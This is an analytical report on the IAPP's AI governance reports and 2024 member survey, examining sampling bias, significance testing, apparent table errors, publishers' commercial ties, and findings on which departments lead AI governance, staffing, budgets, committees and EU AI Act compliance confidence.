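# The IAPP's AI governance reports and what their surveys show about companies

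## The IAPP, its reports and how the surveys were made

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) is a not-for-profit association for people who work on privacy, the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) and related areas of digital regulation. It was founded in 2000 and developed around privacy law. The association calls itself "policy neutral" and reports members in 155 countries on its *Mission and background* page. Members typically handle data protection, auditing, information security, legal compliance or risk management for companies and institutions. Every year the IAPP sends them a questionnaire, the governance survey, about how their employers organize this work. In 2023 it received enough answers on AI for a separate report, and it has since become a source of statistics on how companies staff, fund and oversee AI.

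AI governance means the policies, staff and procedures by which an organization controls the AI it builds or uses. Suppose a retailer's personnel department wants to buy software that ranks job applications. Under a governance program, the department has to register the tool first instead of just buying it. A lawyer then checks it against employment law, an analyst tests whether it marks down older applicants, and a named manager decides whether to buy it and who will review the results six months later.

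The IAPP earns its income mainly from fees. Its revenue in 2024 was $71.3 million, nearly six times that of 2013, according to ProPublica's *International Association Of Privacy Professionals*, a page of tax filings. Program services, the tax category for what a nonprofit earns from its own activities, made up 89.4% of the 2024 total, and none of it came from contributions. The IAPP lists membership at $295 a year and also sells training, conferences and professional certifications, including the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional, or AIGP. The AIGP exam has 100 questions and costs $649 for members and $799 for everyone else, according to the IAPP's *AIGP Exam* page. The certificate lasts two years, and renewing it requires 20 continuing-education credits and a $250 fee, which membership covers.

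### The reports and their partners

The IAPP published four reports on AI governance between 2023 and 2025, each with a commercial partner. Only two of them are based on the governance survey.

The first partner was FTI Consulting, a business advisory firm. Koerner and Frazier's *Privacy and AI Governance Report* drew on interviews with people at organizations in technology, life sciences, telecommunications, banking, staffing and retail. It also used workshops and interactive survey sessions with 120 privacy leaders at an IAPP retreat in July 2022. The report was published in 2023 (FTI for Law Firms, *2023 Privacy and AI Governance Report*, 2023), but the retreat took place four months before the release of ChatGPT, so the evidence gathered there predates most companies' use of generative AI.

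On 5 December 2023, the IAPP announced findings from a larger survey, produced in partnership with the accounting and consulting firm EY (IAPP, 2023). The survey had 43 questions and drew more than 500 responses from over 50 countries. LaLonde and Kanthasamy reported the results in *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*, where they defined their subject as the internal guidelines and practices that organizations follow to develop, deploy or use AI responsibly.

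FTI Consulting was involved again in the next publication, *AI Governance in Practice Report 2024* (Casovan, Jones and Chaudhry, 2024), which came out in June 2024 and which this report calls the Practice Report. It is a guide to law and risk management, and it takes a wider view of AI governance that includes laws, standards and industry practice as well as a company's own rules. FTI Consulting (2024) advertised the guide as an "in-depth study", but the contents it listed were existing frameworks, legal duties and commentary from experts at multinational companies. Neither publisher mentions a survey made for it, so if someone credits a percentage about company practice to the Practice Report, the figure probably comes from one of the IAPP's surveys instead.

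The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), or Profession Report, is the most detailed of the four. The IAPP's partner on it was Credo AI, a company that sells software for overseeing AI. FTI Consulting was not involved. The report combines the governance survey of spring 2024 with case studies of seven companies. It was released on 16 April 2025, according to the trade publication Treasury & Risk (2025).

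| Report | Published | Partner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and AI Governance Report | 2023 | FTI Consulting | Interviews, workshops and survey sessions |
| Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report | December 2023 | EY | Governance survey, May to July 2023 |
| AI Governance in Practice Report 2024 (Practice Report) | June 2024 | FTI Consulting | Law, standards and expert commentary |
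| AI Governance Profession Report 2025 (Profession Report) | April 2025 | Credo AI | Governance survey, April to May 2024, and seven case studies |

People easily confuse the last two, partly because the page footer in the Profession Report reads "AI Governance in Practice Report 2025", which is the FTI guide's title with the year changed. Anyone who copies a citation from the footer will name the wrong report and may credit the wrong partner. The year is also misleading, since the "2025" figures describe the spring of 2024.

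### The 2024 governance survey

Two IAPP reports briefly describe how the association ran its 2024 survey. The Profession Report says that more than 670 people (671, according to one passage) from 45 countries and territories responded, and that 25 questions covered AI governance. The IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024), which presents the privacy answers from the same questionnaire, adds that the association invited all its members worldwide, asked 78 questions in total and kept the survey open for eight weeks in April and May. Respondents therefore rated their confidence in complying with the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, before it came into force that August.

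Of the respondents' organizations, 65% had their headquarters in North America, 24% in Europe, 5% in Asia, 4% in Oceania, and 1% each in Africa and South America. Most businesses in any economy have fewer than 100 employees, but only 8% of respondents worked at organizations that small, while 45% worked at organizations with at least 5,000 employees. Averages over this sample therefore mostly describe large North American and European employers.

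The IAPP doesn't give a response rate in either account. Nor does it mention weighting, the usual practice of counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population in size, region or industry. It also doesn't provide a breakdown of respondents by job. In the privacy report, it calls respondents "privacy pros" and gives separate results for chief privacy officers, so the questionnaire evidently recorded some job titles, but the IAPP doesn't give the counts. Respondents' jobs matter because a privacy officer may know little about what the IT department spends on AI oversight, or may describe the privacy team's part in it as larger than an engineer would.

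It is also unclear whether more than one person could answer for the same employer. The survey counted individuals, but the IAPP writes in the Profession Report that "of surveyed organizations, 77%" are working on AI governance. If three colleagues at one bank replied, the bank may have been counted three times.

The wording of the questions also makes some figures hard to interpret, and the Profession Report has no appendix with the questionnaire. The question behind the 77% appears in one place as whether "your organization" is working on AI governance and in another as whether "you" are. A privacy lawyer with no AI duties at a company with a large AI team could truthfully answer yes to the first and no to the second. Another headline figure, that 47% of respondents put AI governance among their organization's top five strategic priorities, seems to come from a list of privacy priorities.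 One table heading in the Profession Report calls them "strategic privacy priorities", and the privacy report lists the same 47% alongside data inventories and international data transfers. If so, the figure shows that AI governance ranks high among a privacy team's tasks, which is a much weaker finding than a high rank among the company's goals.

### Sampling error and self-selection

Opinion polls usually come with a margin of error. For a share p among n people drawn at random, the conventional 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.77 and n = 671, the margin is 0.032, or about 3 percentage points, so a random sample would put the true share between roughly 74% and 80%.

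The margin grows quickly as the group gets smaller. The Profession Report looks separately at 24 organizations that gave their security department the main responsibility for AI governance. In 29% of them, or seven respondents, the most senior AI governance employee reports to the chief information security officer. The same formula gives a margin of 18 points, for a range of 11% to 47%. The formula is crude for so few people, but the Wilson interval, a better approximation, is also wide, at about 15% to 49%, so the practice could be uncommon or found in nearly half of such organizations.

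Both calculations assume a random sample, but the IAPP used a convenience sample, meaning people who chose to answer. These people or their employers had cared enough about privacy or AI to join the IAPP, so a company with nobody in such a role had almost no chance of being included. Of those invited, only people willing to answer 78 questions took part. One version of the IAPP's *Mission and background* page lists more than 90,000 members. That figure is not for spring 2024, but if membership was anywhere near that then, fewer than 1% of members replied.

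A low response rate can bias a survey if those who reply differ from those who don't. That may have happened here, since members whose employers are busy with AI governance have more to report and more interest in the results. If, as a hypothetical example, such members were twice as likely to respond as the rest, a true share of 63% among all members would appear in the survey as 77%. That error of 14 points would be more than four times the calculated margin, and a larger sample recruited in the same way would not reduce it. The IAPP has not published a comparison of respondents with its membership, so nobody outside the association can tell whether the real distortion is bigger, smaller or absent.

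Comparisons within the sample are somewhat more reliable than the totals. If enthusiasm inflates the answers from large and small companies by a similar amount, the gap between them may still be roughly right. But the inflation could differ, for instance if only the keenest members at small firms reply.

### What the arrows mean

Many figures in the Profession Report carry a small arrow. The IAPP uses an upward arrow for a figure "significantly higher than the rest of the sample" at the 95% level, and a downward arrow for one significantly lower. At that level, chance alone will produce an arrow in about one of every 20 comparisons between groups that do not really differ.

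One table breaks down the departments that will take on more AI governance work by the number of people who do such work now and the number the organization will need in the next year. It has 17 rows and 16 columns of results, or 272 cells. If there were no real differences, about 14 cells (272 × 0.05) would still have arrows by chance. (The cells overlap because one respondent could name many departments, so false arrows would tend to cluster, but the expected number stays the same.) The table has 61 arrows, so much of the pattern is probably real within this sample, and larger teams do seem to involve more departments. However, up to about a quarter of the arrows could be accidents, and nothing distinguishes those from the rest. Statisticians often tighten the threshold when they run many tests, most simply by dividing 5% by the number of tests, but the IAPP does not mention any such correction.

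Some of the arrows look wrong for other reasons. The last column covers organizations that need more than 100 additional people, and every figure in it is 0%, 50% or 100%. Together with the column's share of the sample, which rounds to zero, this implies that it has two respondents. One of them named public relations, and that 50% has an upward arrow. But 7% of all respondents named public relations, so the chance that at least one of any two would do so is 1 − 0.93², or about 14%, which is not significant at the 5% level. Elsewhere in the table, the figure of 56% for legal and compliance has a downward arrow, although the overall figure is lower, at 55%. Most likely, the test compared respondents only with others who had answered the staffing question, whose figures were higher, while the overall column included everyone.

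### The publishers' interests

Both publishers gain when companies spend more on AI governance. The IAPP (2024) put the AIGP exam on sale on 2 April 2024, the same month the survey opened, and its president, J. Trevor Hughes, cited an "urgent need" to professionalize the workforce in the launch announcement. The Profession Report quotes an executive at the technology company HCLTech who holds the AIGP and recommends it to job applicants. Credo AI, which describes itself as "the leading governance platform", sells its software at custom prices on Microsoft Marketplace. Its global policy director, Evi Fuelle, co-signed the report's foreword and executive summary. The summary opens by claiming that AI governance "has proved its value to organizations", although none of the published survey answers measures money earned, costs saved or harm prevented.

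The publishers also have ties to two of the seven companies in the case studies, Mastercard and IBM. The IAPP's tax filing for 2024 lists Caroline Louveaux, Mastercard's chief privacy and data responsibility officer, as vice chair of the board. Another board member, Christina Montgomery, appears on the IAPP's *AI Governance Center* page as IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Mastercard is also a Credo AI customer, according to AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026), though it may have become one after the case study. These ties gave the publishers reasons to present the programs favorably, though they don't show that the descriptions are false. The two case studies don't mention the connections.

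To their credit, the publishers printed dozens of detailed tables, which made the checks above possible. They warn that the data do not show whether AI use or AI governance came first, that their measure of a program's maturity is subjective, and that a committee that signals maturity at a large company might be irrelevant at a small one. They also published results that don't help sales. The IAPP sells professional training and certification, but only 13% of respondents named a lack of training or certification as an obstacle, which puts it third from the bottom of 21 listed challenges.

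Readers can easily miss the caveats. The one-page infographic for the IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) states that "77% of organizations are currently working on AI governance", but it doesn't give the sample size or survey date, or mention that the respondents were IAPP members.

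## Where AI governance sits, who does it and what it costs

In spring 2024, 77% of respondents to the governance survey said their organization was working on AI governance. The IAPP put the share at 88% to 90% among organizations that already used AI for process automation, automated decision-making, data analysis, personalized experiences or customer interactions. Among organizations that didn't use AI, it was 30%.

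The IAPP takes the 30% as a possible sign of a "governance first" approach, in which companies set up oversight before they adopt the technology. The same chart has better evidence for this, since 76% of the organizations that expected to start using AI within 12 months were working on AI governance, almost the same share as in the whole sample. But the IAPP doesn't define "working on", so a bank with a full-time team and a small firm whose lawyer had begun to draft a chatbot policy could both answer yes.

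Larger organizations were much more likely to be working on AI governance. Organizations with fewer than 100 employees made up 5% of those working on it and 20% of those not working on it. Since 77% of all respondents said their organizations were working on it, the share among these small organizations was (0.05 × 0.77) / (0.05 × 0.77 + 0.20 × 0.23), or about 46%. The same calculation gives about 64% for organizations with 100 to 999 employees and 94% for those with more than 80,000. The overall share would therefore be much lower in a sample with the same proportion of small firms as the economy.

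### The lead department

No single department dominated. Privacy had the main responsibility for AI governance in 22% of cases, and legal and compliance in another 22%. Risk management and executive leadership had about 4% each, and nobody named marketing or human resources. The table lists the six most common choices, along with the executive the most senior AI governance employee most often reports to and the share of organizations with an AI governance budget below $100,000.

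| Primary function | Share of organizations | Most common reporting line | Budget below $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | General counsel (34%) | 66% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% | General counsel (56%) | 66% |
| IT | 17% | Chief information officer (43%) | 65% |
| Data governance | 10% | CEO (24%) | 48% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% | General counsel or chief compliance officer (26% each) | 61% |
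| Security | 5% | Chief information security officer (29%) | 71% |

In its executive summary, the IAPP writes that "50% of AI governance professionals" typically belong to ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. The figure is evidently the sum of 22%, 22% and 6%, so it describes half of the organizations rather than half of the professionals. An employer with one part-time privacy lawyer counts as much as one with 60 specialists.

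The IAPP adds that very few organizations have a stand-alone department for AI governance. In December 2023, it announced that 60% of organizations either had a dedicated AI governance function or would probably establish one within 12 months. Both statements can be true, because a "function" may be three people inside the privacy office. But interest in separate teams seems to have faded. In the IAPP's privacy report on the 2024 survey, far fewer respondents than before ranked setting up such a team among their priorities, and the IAPP infers that employers were giving the work to existing teams.

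In the case studies, which department ran AI governance often depended on the company's history. At the staffing company Randstad, the legal and data protection department spotted the legal implications of machine learning as early as 2018 and brought in IT. The program moved further from IT after the chief technology officer left. IBM gave the job to its Chief Privacy Office, which it later renamed the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. Cohere, a startup that builds AI models, has a Responsible Machine Learning team in which engineers work with lawyers and policy staff.

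The survey probably overstates the role of privacy and legal departments, because it went to IAPP members. At launch, the IAPP (2024) said the survey aimed to collect data on "privacy governance and compliance behaviors", although the questions also covered AI. A privacy officer has less reason to answer at a company where engineers oversee AI with little help from lawyers. If organizations where privacy or legal leads AI governance were only 1.3 times as likely as others to end up in the sample, IT's true share would equal each of theirs. If they were twice as likely, the true shares would be about 14% each for privacy and legal, and 22% for IT.

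According to the IAPP, 55% of privacy professionals worked in functions with AI governance duties, more than twice the share who said that privacy was in charge. Many of them evidently saw their team as supporting AI governance rather than leading it, so respondents were not simply naming their own department.

The respondents' answers about IT are harder to trust. IT led AI governance at 10% to 13% of the organizations that used AI for the five listed purposes, at 28% of those that didn't use AI, and at 40% of those where the respondent was unsure. The IAPP concludes that organizations with AI governance in IT are less likely to use AI. But a privacy officer who doesn't know whether the company uses AI may also be guessing that IT leads its AI governance. The IAPP sometimes misleadingly calls the organizations where IT leads "respondents working in IT", though the tables sort organizations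 by lead department, not respondents by job.

The department that leads AI governance also varies with company size. Organizations where ethics and compliance led had 43,460 employees on average, compared with 18,091 where legal and compliance led and 24,565 in the whole sample. The IAPP suggests that large companies can afford a separate ethics department, while smaller ones give the work to their legal teams.

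Whichever department leads, others usually help. Respondents said privacy would help in 57% of cases, legal and compliance in 55%, security in 53% and IT in 52%. These figures exclude organizations where the department already leads. Adding those organizations brings total involvement to about 79% for privacy, 77% for legal and compliance, 69% for IT and 58% for security. Product development, which often builds the AI features that customers use, would help in only 25% of cases. Some of this help was still planned, since the IAPP's infographic lists departments that "have or will have" additional responsibility.

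### Reporting lines and seniority

The most senior AI governance employee ultimately reported to the general counsel or head of legal in 23% of organizations, to the CEO in 17% and to the chief information officer in 14%. As the table shows, the reporting line tends to follow the department that leads AI governance. If the sample has too many privacy and legal departments, the 23% figure is also too high.

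Smaller organizations were more likely to have AI governance report to the CEO. Those with fewer than 1,000 employees made up 28% of the sample but 46% of the organizations with this reporting line, so it isn't necessarily a sign that a company considers AI governance important.

The most senior AI governance employee was a C-suite executive in 11% of organizations, a vice president of some grade in 50%, a director in 19%, and a manager or analyst in the remaining 20%. The IAPP gives no figures on how much time these people spent on AI. The most senior employee could be a full-time head of AI governance or a general counsel who chairs a monthly meeting on AI.

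### How many people

The IAPP reports that only 10 of 671 organizations (1.5%) will not need additional staff in the next 12 months. Its infographic presents this as "98% anticipate needing additional employees". Both claims depend on a survey question whose exact wording the IAPP did not print.

The IAPP's descriptions of the question differ in meaning. One table heading in the Profession Report refers to "people needed for AI governance in the next year". Elsewhere the IAPP writes of people whom organizations will need "to task" with AI governance, of "additional" staff and of organizations "hiring" a given number. A company that has six people on AI governance and is happy with six would answer six if asked how many it will need next year, but zero if asked how many more it will need. If the question was about the total, the 10 organizations need nobody at all for AI governance, and the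 survey didn't measure how many were satisfied with their staffing.

The denominator is also wrong. The IAPP's chart shows 2% of organizations needing nobody, but 10 out of 671 would round to 1%. The IAPP also says 80 organizations needed 11 to 20 people, which the chart shows as 13%. Together with the other percentages, this implies that about 600 people answered the question. At most 520 or so respondents said their organization was working on AI governance, so more than 70 of the answers on staffing came from organizations that weren't working on it.

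The tables allow a rough test of the two readings. In the column for organizations with 11 to 20 people on AI governance, every percentage matches a whole number of respondents out of 45, so the group probably had 45 members. By the same method, about 74 organizations had more than 10 people on AI governance at the time of the survey, and about 122 needed more than 10 in the next year. If the 122 meant total staff, a moderate number of programs expected to grow. If they meant new hires, more organizations planned to add over 10 people than already had over 10, which is hard to reconcile with the IAPP's remark that it saw "no indication that these teams will grow significantly in 2025".

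Recruitment was also rare. Only 8% of respondents said their organization was recruiting an AI governance professional, and the share was only 10% even among those working on AI governance. The IAPP does print the wording of this question, which asks what skills the organization is "currently recruiting for". The privacy report has a similar result, at about 9% of organizations, since 62% had no recruitment plans and 23% of the rest wanted an AI governance professional. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because most of the other jobs on the list were privacy jobs and respondents may have overlooked vacancies in engineering or data science, but it is still far below 98%. The evidence suggests that nearly all organizations expected to need someone to work on AI governance, and that most meant to use people they already had.

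The average also needs care. Of those who answered, 78% expected to need 1 to 10 people, 13% needed 11 to 20, 7% needed more than 20 and 2% needed none. The IAPP gives a mean of 9.8. Taking the midpoint of each band in its chart (5.5 people for the band from 1 to 10, and so on) gives nearly the same result:

0.78 × 5.5 + 0.13 × 15.5 + 0.03 × 25.5 + 0.01 × 35.5 + 0.02 × 45.5 + 0.01 × 88 ≈ 9.2

The remaining gap may be due to rounding, since the chart shows 0% for two bands that contain a few very large answers. The 7% of organizations that needed more than 20 people account for almost a third of the mean of 9.2, which would be 6.8 without them. Many of these organizations were very large. Among those that needed 41 to 50 people, 62% had more than 80,000 employees.

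Even 6.8 may be too high for a typical organization. The IAPP doesn't say whether it averaged exact numbers or the midpoints of bands. If it used midpoints, it counted everyone in the lowest band, 1 to 10, as needing 5.5 people. If the average answer in that band was 3, the overall mean would fall from 9.2 to about 7.3. It is safer to say that a typical organization needs between 1 and 10 people than to say it needs about 10.

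According to a section heading in the Profession Report, North American organizations have larger AI governance teams than European ones. That holds for teams of 11 to 20 people, where 91% of the organizations had their headquarters in North America, compared with 65% of the sample. It doesn't hold for teams of more than 30 people. By the counting method above, Europe had about 9 of the 19 organizations with teams that large (47%), but only 24% of respondents. Both groups are too small to support a general claim about the two regions.

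The IAPP may publish newer figures. It surveyed its members again from April to June 2025, and *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) announced further publications on team size, budgets and recruiting.

### Budgets

In an IAPP survey, 64% of respondents said their AI governance budget was less than sufficient for their obligations and objectives, 18% said it was sufficient or better, and 19% were unsure. Most people would like a bigger budget, and the complaint was about as common in privacy, a more established field. In the same survey, 74% of respondents called their privacy budget less than sufficient, compared with 78% for AI governance when those who were unsure are left out.

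About 64% of organizations had AI governance budgets under $100,000, while the median privacy budget was $375,000. The IAPP doesn't publish an overall distribution, so the 64% is an estimate made by weighting the last column of the table above by each department's share. It is unclear whether respondents counted salaries. If they did, $100,000 would come to $20,000 a person for a team of five, far below a professional salary in North America or Western Europe, which is another reason to think that most of the people "needed" were existing employees on another department's payroll.

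The share of respondents who called their budget sufficient rose with its size, from 12% below $100,000 to 23% between $100,000 and $999,999, 27% between $1 million and $4.9 million, and 62% above $5 million. In the $1 million to $4.9 million band, 55% called their budget insufficient. The pattern reversed above $5 million, where only 31% did, yet the IAPP writes that these budgets "show the same pattern" as the band below. An arrow also marks the 62% as significantly lower than the rest of the sample, although the overall figure is 18%.

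The top group was probably very small. Its answers of 62%, 31% and 8% match 8, 4 and 1 out of 13 respondents, and the 38% that were recruiting match 5 out of 13. The IAPP doesn't state the group's size, but if this inference from rounded percentages is right, the finding about large budgets is based on eight respondents.

The table of headcount by budget has a more serious mistake. The columns for budgets under $100,000 and over $5 million are identical in all six rows, so the two groups appear to have the same mix of organization sizes. In the column for $1 million to $4.9 million, 85% of organizations have more than 80,000 employees, and the other rows are 8%, 8% and zeros. These percentages match 11, 1 and 1 out of 13, and the group above $5 million appears to have 13 organizations.

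The column labels have most likely shifted by one place. Each of the first three columns seems to describe the next higher budget band, the real column for the smallest budgets is missing, and a copy of the first column fills the gap at the end. Organizations with 100 to 999 employees were 20% of the sample but are no more than 7% of any budget column, so a column with many small organizations has probably dropped out. Small organizations could also have skipped the question, but that wouldn't explain why the first and last columns are identical. The IAPP's general conclusion that larger employers have larger budgets still holds after the correction, but the individual cells are not safe to quote.

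### Skills and obstacles

In its executive summary, the IAPP reports that 23.5% of respondents named a shortage of qualified AI professionals, but its chart of obstacles gives 31%. The most likely explanation is that only people whose organizations were working on AI governance were asked about obstacles. In that case, about 158 people named the shortage, which is 31% of the roughly 517 who were asked and 23.5% of all 671 respondents. The other percentages in the chart would then also describe only those organizations.

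A shortage of talent tied for seventh among the 21 listed obstacles, although the executive summary calls access to talent a significant challenge. Respondents most often cited poor understanding of AI and its underlying technologies and poor understanding within the organization of its compliance duties (49% each). Next came unclear expectations for AI (39%), too few resources for the work required (37%) and a lack of representation at senior levels (35%). Fewer cited budget constraints (32%), and only 10% cited a lack of board support.

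In the same survey, the most common obstacle to privacy compliance was budget constraints, at 56%, followed by poor understanding of the duties, at 50%. Respondents were about equally unhappy with their privacy and AI governance budgets, but they were much less likely to name money as an obstacle to AI governance. One plausible reason is that an organization has to work out what its AI program should do before a lack of money can hold the program back.

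The IAPP also reports a "very strong correlation" between obstacles and underfunding. For each of the eight main obstacles, 68% to 83% of those who named it called their budget insufficient, compared with 64% overall. More money might remove some of these obstacles, but the correlation could also reflect respondents' frustration. The same person answered both questions, and someone frustrated with the program is likely to tick more obstacles and rate the budget poorly.

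The IAPP describes the ideal AI governance candidate as someone who understands AI, has experience in governance, risk and compliance, and can turn legal requirements into workable policies. Large companies can divide these tasks. IBM has a core team of project managers and specialists in software, law and compliance, and places more compliance specialists in its business units to help assess new AI systems. The IAPP expects smaller companies to look for one person who can do everything. This account draws largely on the case studies, and the published survey results don't measure what skills AI governance staff had.

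Respondents were also asked about reporting on AI governance, for example to the board. The most common problem was a lack of tangible metrics, which 61% named, while 44% lacked a clear mandate and 23% said the board didn't understand AI. A company can count the AI tools it has reviewed much more easily than it can show how many discriminatory decisions or data leaks those reviews prevented.

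## What the reports say makes a program mature

The IAPP often calls AI governance programs "mature" in the Profession Report, but it has no scale for maturity, such as a set of levels or a checklist. It infers maturity from survey questions on other subjects. The main signs are confidence in complying with the EU AI Act, an adequate budget, few reported problems and, at larger companies, an AI governance committee. The IAPP then examines which factors are associated with these signs, such as company size, the department in charge and the rank of the person leading the work.

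The IAPP treats some features, such as an adequate budget, as signs of maturity, and then reports that organizations with those features tend to have mature programs. Company size can also skew the results. Large companies can more easily spare people for a committee, so a measure that counts committees will favor them even if smaller companies control their AI equally well.

One survey item mentioned maturity directly. When asked what made it hard to report on AI governance, 51% of respondents chose a lack of maturity that hindered reporting to the board. An immature program doesn't always make reporting to the board harder, so the item is an imperfect check on the IAPP's indirect signs of maturity.

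### Confidence and the choice of department

In the Profession Report, 52% of respondents were somewhat or totally confident that their organization could comply with the EU AI Act, and 14% were not at all confident. Another 23% said the law didn't apply to their organization, and 12% didn't know or had no opinion. The report doesn't separate the somewhat confident from the totally confident. The IAPP's privacy report on the same survey does separate them for privacy law, where 70% were somewhat confident and only 21% totally confident.

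Confidence in complying with the AI Act was 67% where privacy led AI governance, 74% where ethics and compliance led, and 36% where IT led. The IAPP concludes that either privacy or ethics and compliance is "likely the better choice" to lead, and that IT and internal audit are "poor candidates". But it says in its executive summary that there is "no clear best practice" for where to put the people responsible for AI governance.

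The gap between privacy and IT is so large that it is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. Privacy led at roughly 115 organizations and IT at roughly 90, which gives margins of error of about 9 and 10 points, not counting the sample's other biases. The results for the smaller groups are much weaker. Ethics and compliance led at about 34 organizations, judging by the rounded percentages in another table. Its margin of error is therefore about 15 points, and its 74% is not clearly higher than privacy's 67%. The IAPP's case against audit is that 38% of those respondents were not at all confident, but audit led at only about eight organizations, so that figure represents three people.

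The IAPP gives no confidence figure for organizations led by legal and compliance, although they were as common as those led by privacy. A rough estimate is possible. The overall 52% includes organizations that weren't working on AI governance. Among those that were, confidence averaged about 60%, judging by the IAPP's figures for each rank of leader. If x is the average for the 55% of organizations led by neither privacy, ethics and compliance nor IT, then:

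0.22 × 67 + 0.06 × 74 + 0.17 × 36 + 0.55x ≈ 60

This gives an x of about 63%. Privacy was therefore only slightly ahead of the typical alternative, and IT was the exception.

IT's low figure may have little to do with how well IT departments govern AI. IT led more often at organizations that didn't use AI, where only 19% of respondents were confident but 46% said the law didn't apply to them. Every "not in scope" answer lowers the share who are confident, even though it isn't evidence of a weak program. The IAPP doesn't break down these answers by department, so the size of the effect is unknown.

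Ethics and compliance departments also tended to lead AI governance at larger organizations, where the IAPP reports higher confidence. A fairer test would compare departments at companies of similar size that use AI in similar ways.

Many respondents may also have been rating their own department. A privacy officer would be rating close colleagues at a company where the privacy team leads AI governance, but another team at a company where IT leads it. A survey of IT managers might have produced a different ranking.

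### A misread table on IT

The IAPP also argues against placing AI governance in IT, writing that organizations that do so "overwhelmingly reported an absence of a clear mandate". These organizations made up 21% of those that reported the problem, compared with 17% of all respondents. But 21% is not an overwhelming share, and it doesn't measure how many IT-led organizations had the problem.

To find the rate among IT-led organizations, one also needs to know how common the problem was. The IAPP's chart of reporting problems puts it at 44%. The calculation is then:

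0.21 × 0.44 / 0.17 ≈ 0.54

About 54% of IT-led organizations lacked a clear mandate, compared with about 42% of the others. These percentages are calculated from rounded published figures, so the first could be anywhere from 51% to 58%. The calculation also assumes that the same people answered the questions about departments and problems, which the IAPP doesn't confirm.

IT-led organizations reported the problem somewhat more often, and they were also more likely to say that expectations for AI were unclear. However, IT may not have caused either problem. A company that has never decided who is responsible for AI may leave it with IT by default, because IT installs the software.

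The same method gives the share of organizations in each group that complained about a lack of maturity.

| Primary function | No clear mandate | Lack of maturity hinders reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 44% | 56% |
| Legal and compliance | 36% | 42% |
| IT | 54% | 48% |
| All | 44% | 51% |

Privacy-led organizations complained about immaturity somewhat more often than IT-led ones. The IAPP doesn't mark any of the differences on this item as significant, so they don't support the idea that either department runs more mature programs.

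### Evidence of actual compliance

In spring 2024, nobody could have checked the respondents' confidence against their conduct, because the law wasn't yet in force. Most of its rules took effect in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed those for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). High-risk systems are those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives software that sorts job applicants' CVs as an example.

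The IAPP's privacy report calls confidence only "one possible proxy measure" of compliance, and compares respondents' confidence with whether their organizations had recent data breaches. Of respondents who were not at all confident in their organization's privacy compliance, 76% worked somewhere that had suffered a breach in the past year, well above the share in the whole sample. This doesn't show that confidence predicts compliance, because a breach may have lowered the respondents' confidence. The Profession Report has no similar comparison for AI.

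Records would be better evidence. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organization that uses a high-risk system to assign trained people with the authority to oversee it, and to keep its logs for at least six months. An employer must tell affected workers before using such a system in the workplace. *Article 16 obligations of providers of high risk AI systems* lists further duties for a company that sells one, including a formal assessment before the sale and a signed declaration that the system complies.

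An auditor could ask an employer that uses CV-sorting software who oversees it, what training that person had, and where last month's logs are. If the IAPP had results from audits like this for even a few dozen respondents, it could test whether confident organizations passed more often.

Other researchers have used evidence that doesn't depend on companies rating themselves. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about eight promises. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) cites a check of regulatory filings from 100 of the largest US money managers. Of the 75 that disclosed using AI, only 24 disclosed a formal governance policy. Both methods can miss work that companies don't disclose.

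Surveys can cover something more concrete than confidence. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) reports a survey that covered whether organizations' AI Act policies were drafts or were enforced and audited. Most organizations were still at an early stage of preparation, and few had fully implemented policies that they continuously monitored. The survey had only 15 participants, so it is weak evidence about companies in general, but the IAPP could ask its members the same question.

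### AI governance committees

In the Profession Report, 39% of respondents said their organization had an AI governance committee. The share was 49% among organizations working on AI governance and 5% among the rest. The IAPP counted any group that discussed AI, whether or not it also covered other topics, so a risk committee that discusses AI only briefly each quarter would qualify.

The IAPP claims that organizations with an "empowered and effective" committee have fewer problems with AI and with reporting on AI governance. The published results show only which organizations had a committee, not whether it was empowered or effective. The pattern in the results is also narrower than the claim suggests.

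For each of 16 problems, the IAPP gives the share of affected organizations that had a committee. The right comparison is with 49%, because apparently only organizations working on AI governance answered these questions. The share was significantly lower for five of the problems:

- AI governance lacks representation at senior levels (39%)
- expectations for AI are unclear (43%)
- AI governance has no clear mandate (41%)
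- the board doesn't understand AI (40%)
- the board doesn't understand AI governance (37%)

The figures imply that about 37% of organizations with a committee lacked a clear mandate, compared with 51% of those without a committee. Among organizations reporting each of the other 11 problems, such as tight budgets, staff shortages and a lack of metrics, between 45% and 51% had a committee. Organizations with committees reported a lack of maturity about as often as those without, although the IAPP treats committees as a sign of maturity at larger companies.

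All five problems involve direction or attention from senior leaders. A committee could help with these, for example by making executives agree on who approves new AI tools. But a board that already understands AI may be more likely to set up a committee. Company size could also contribute, since large companies tend to have bigger AI governance teams, and committees were much more common at organizations that needed more than 10 people for the work.

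A one-time survey can't show which of these explanations is right, because they all predict the same pattern. The IAPP would have to survey the same companies before and after some of them formed committees, then check whether problems declined faster at those companies than at similar ones without a committee. The IAPP admits that it can't tell whether AI use or the committee came first, but it isn't as cautious in its claim about problems.

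### The rank of the leader

The IAPP also writes that C-suite leadership is "generally correlated with less mature AI governance programs" and that more mature organizations seem to settle on a senior vice president, vice president or senior manager to lead the program. Its own figures do little to support this. The table leaves out the two lowest ranks, which had very few respondents, but the averages in the last row include them.

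| Most senior AI governance employee | Has a committee | Confident of complying | Says law doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-suite | 53% | 52% | 28% |
| Executive vice president | 52% | 69% | 21% |
| Senior vice president | 59% | 71% | 12% |
| Vice president | 50% | 51% | 27% |
| Director | 53% | 53% | 21% |
| Senior manager | 29% | 61% | 17% |
| Manager | 36% | 58% | 27% |
| Average, weighted by group size | 49% | 60% | 21% |

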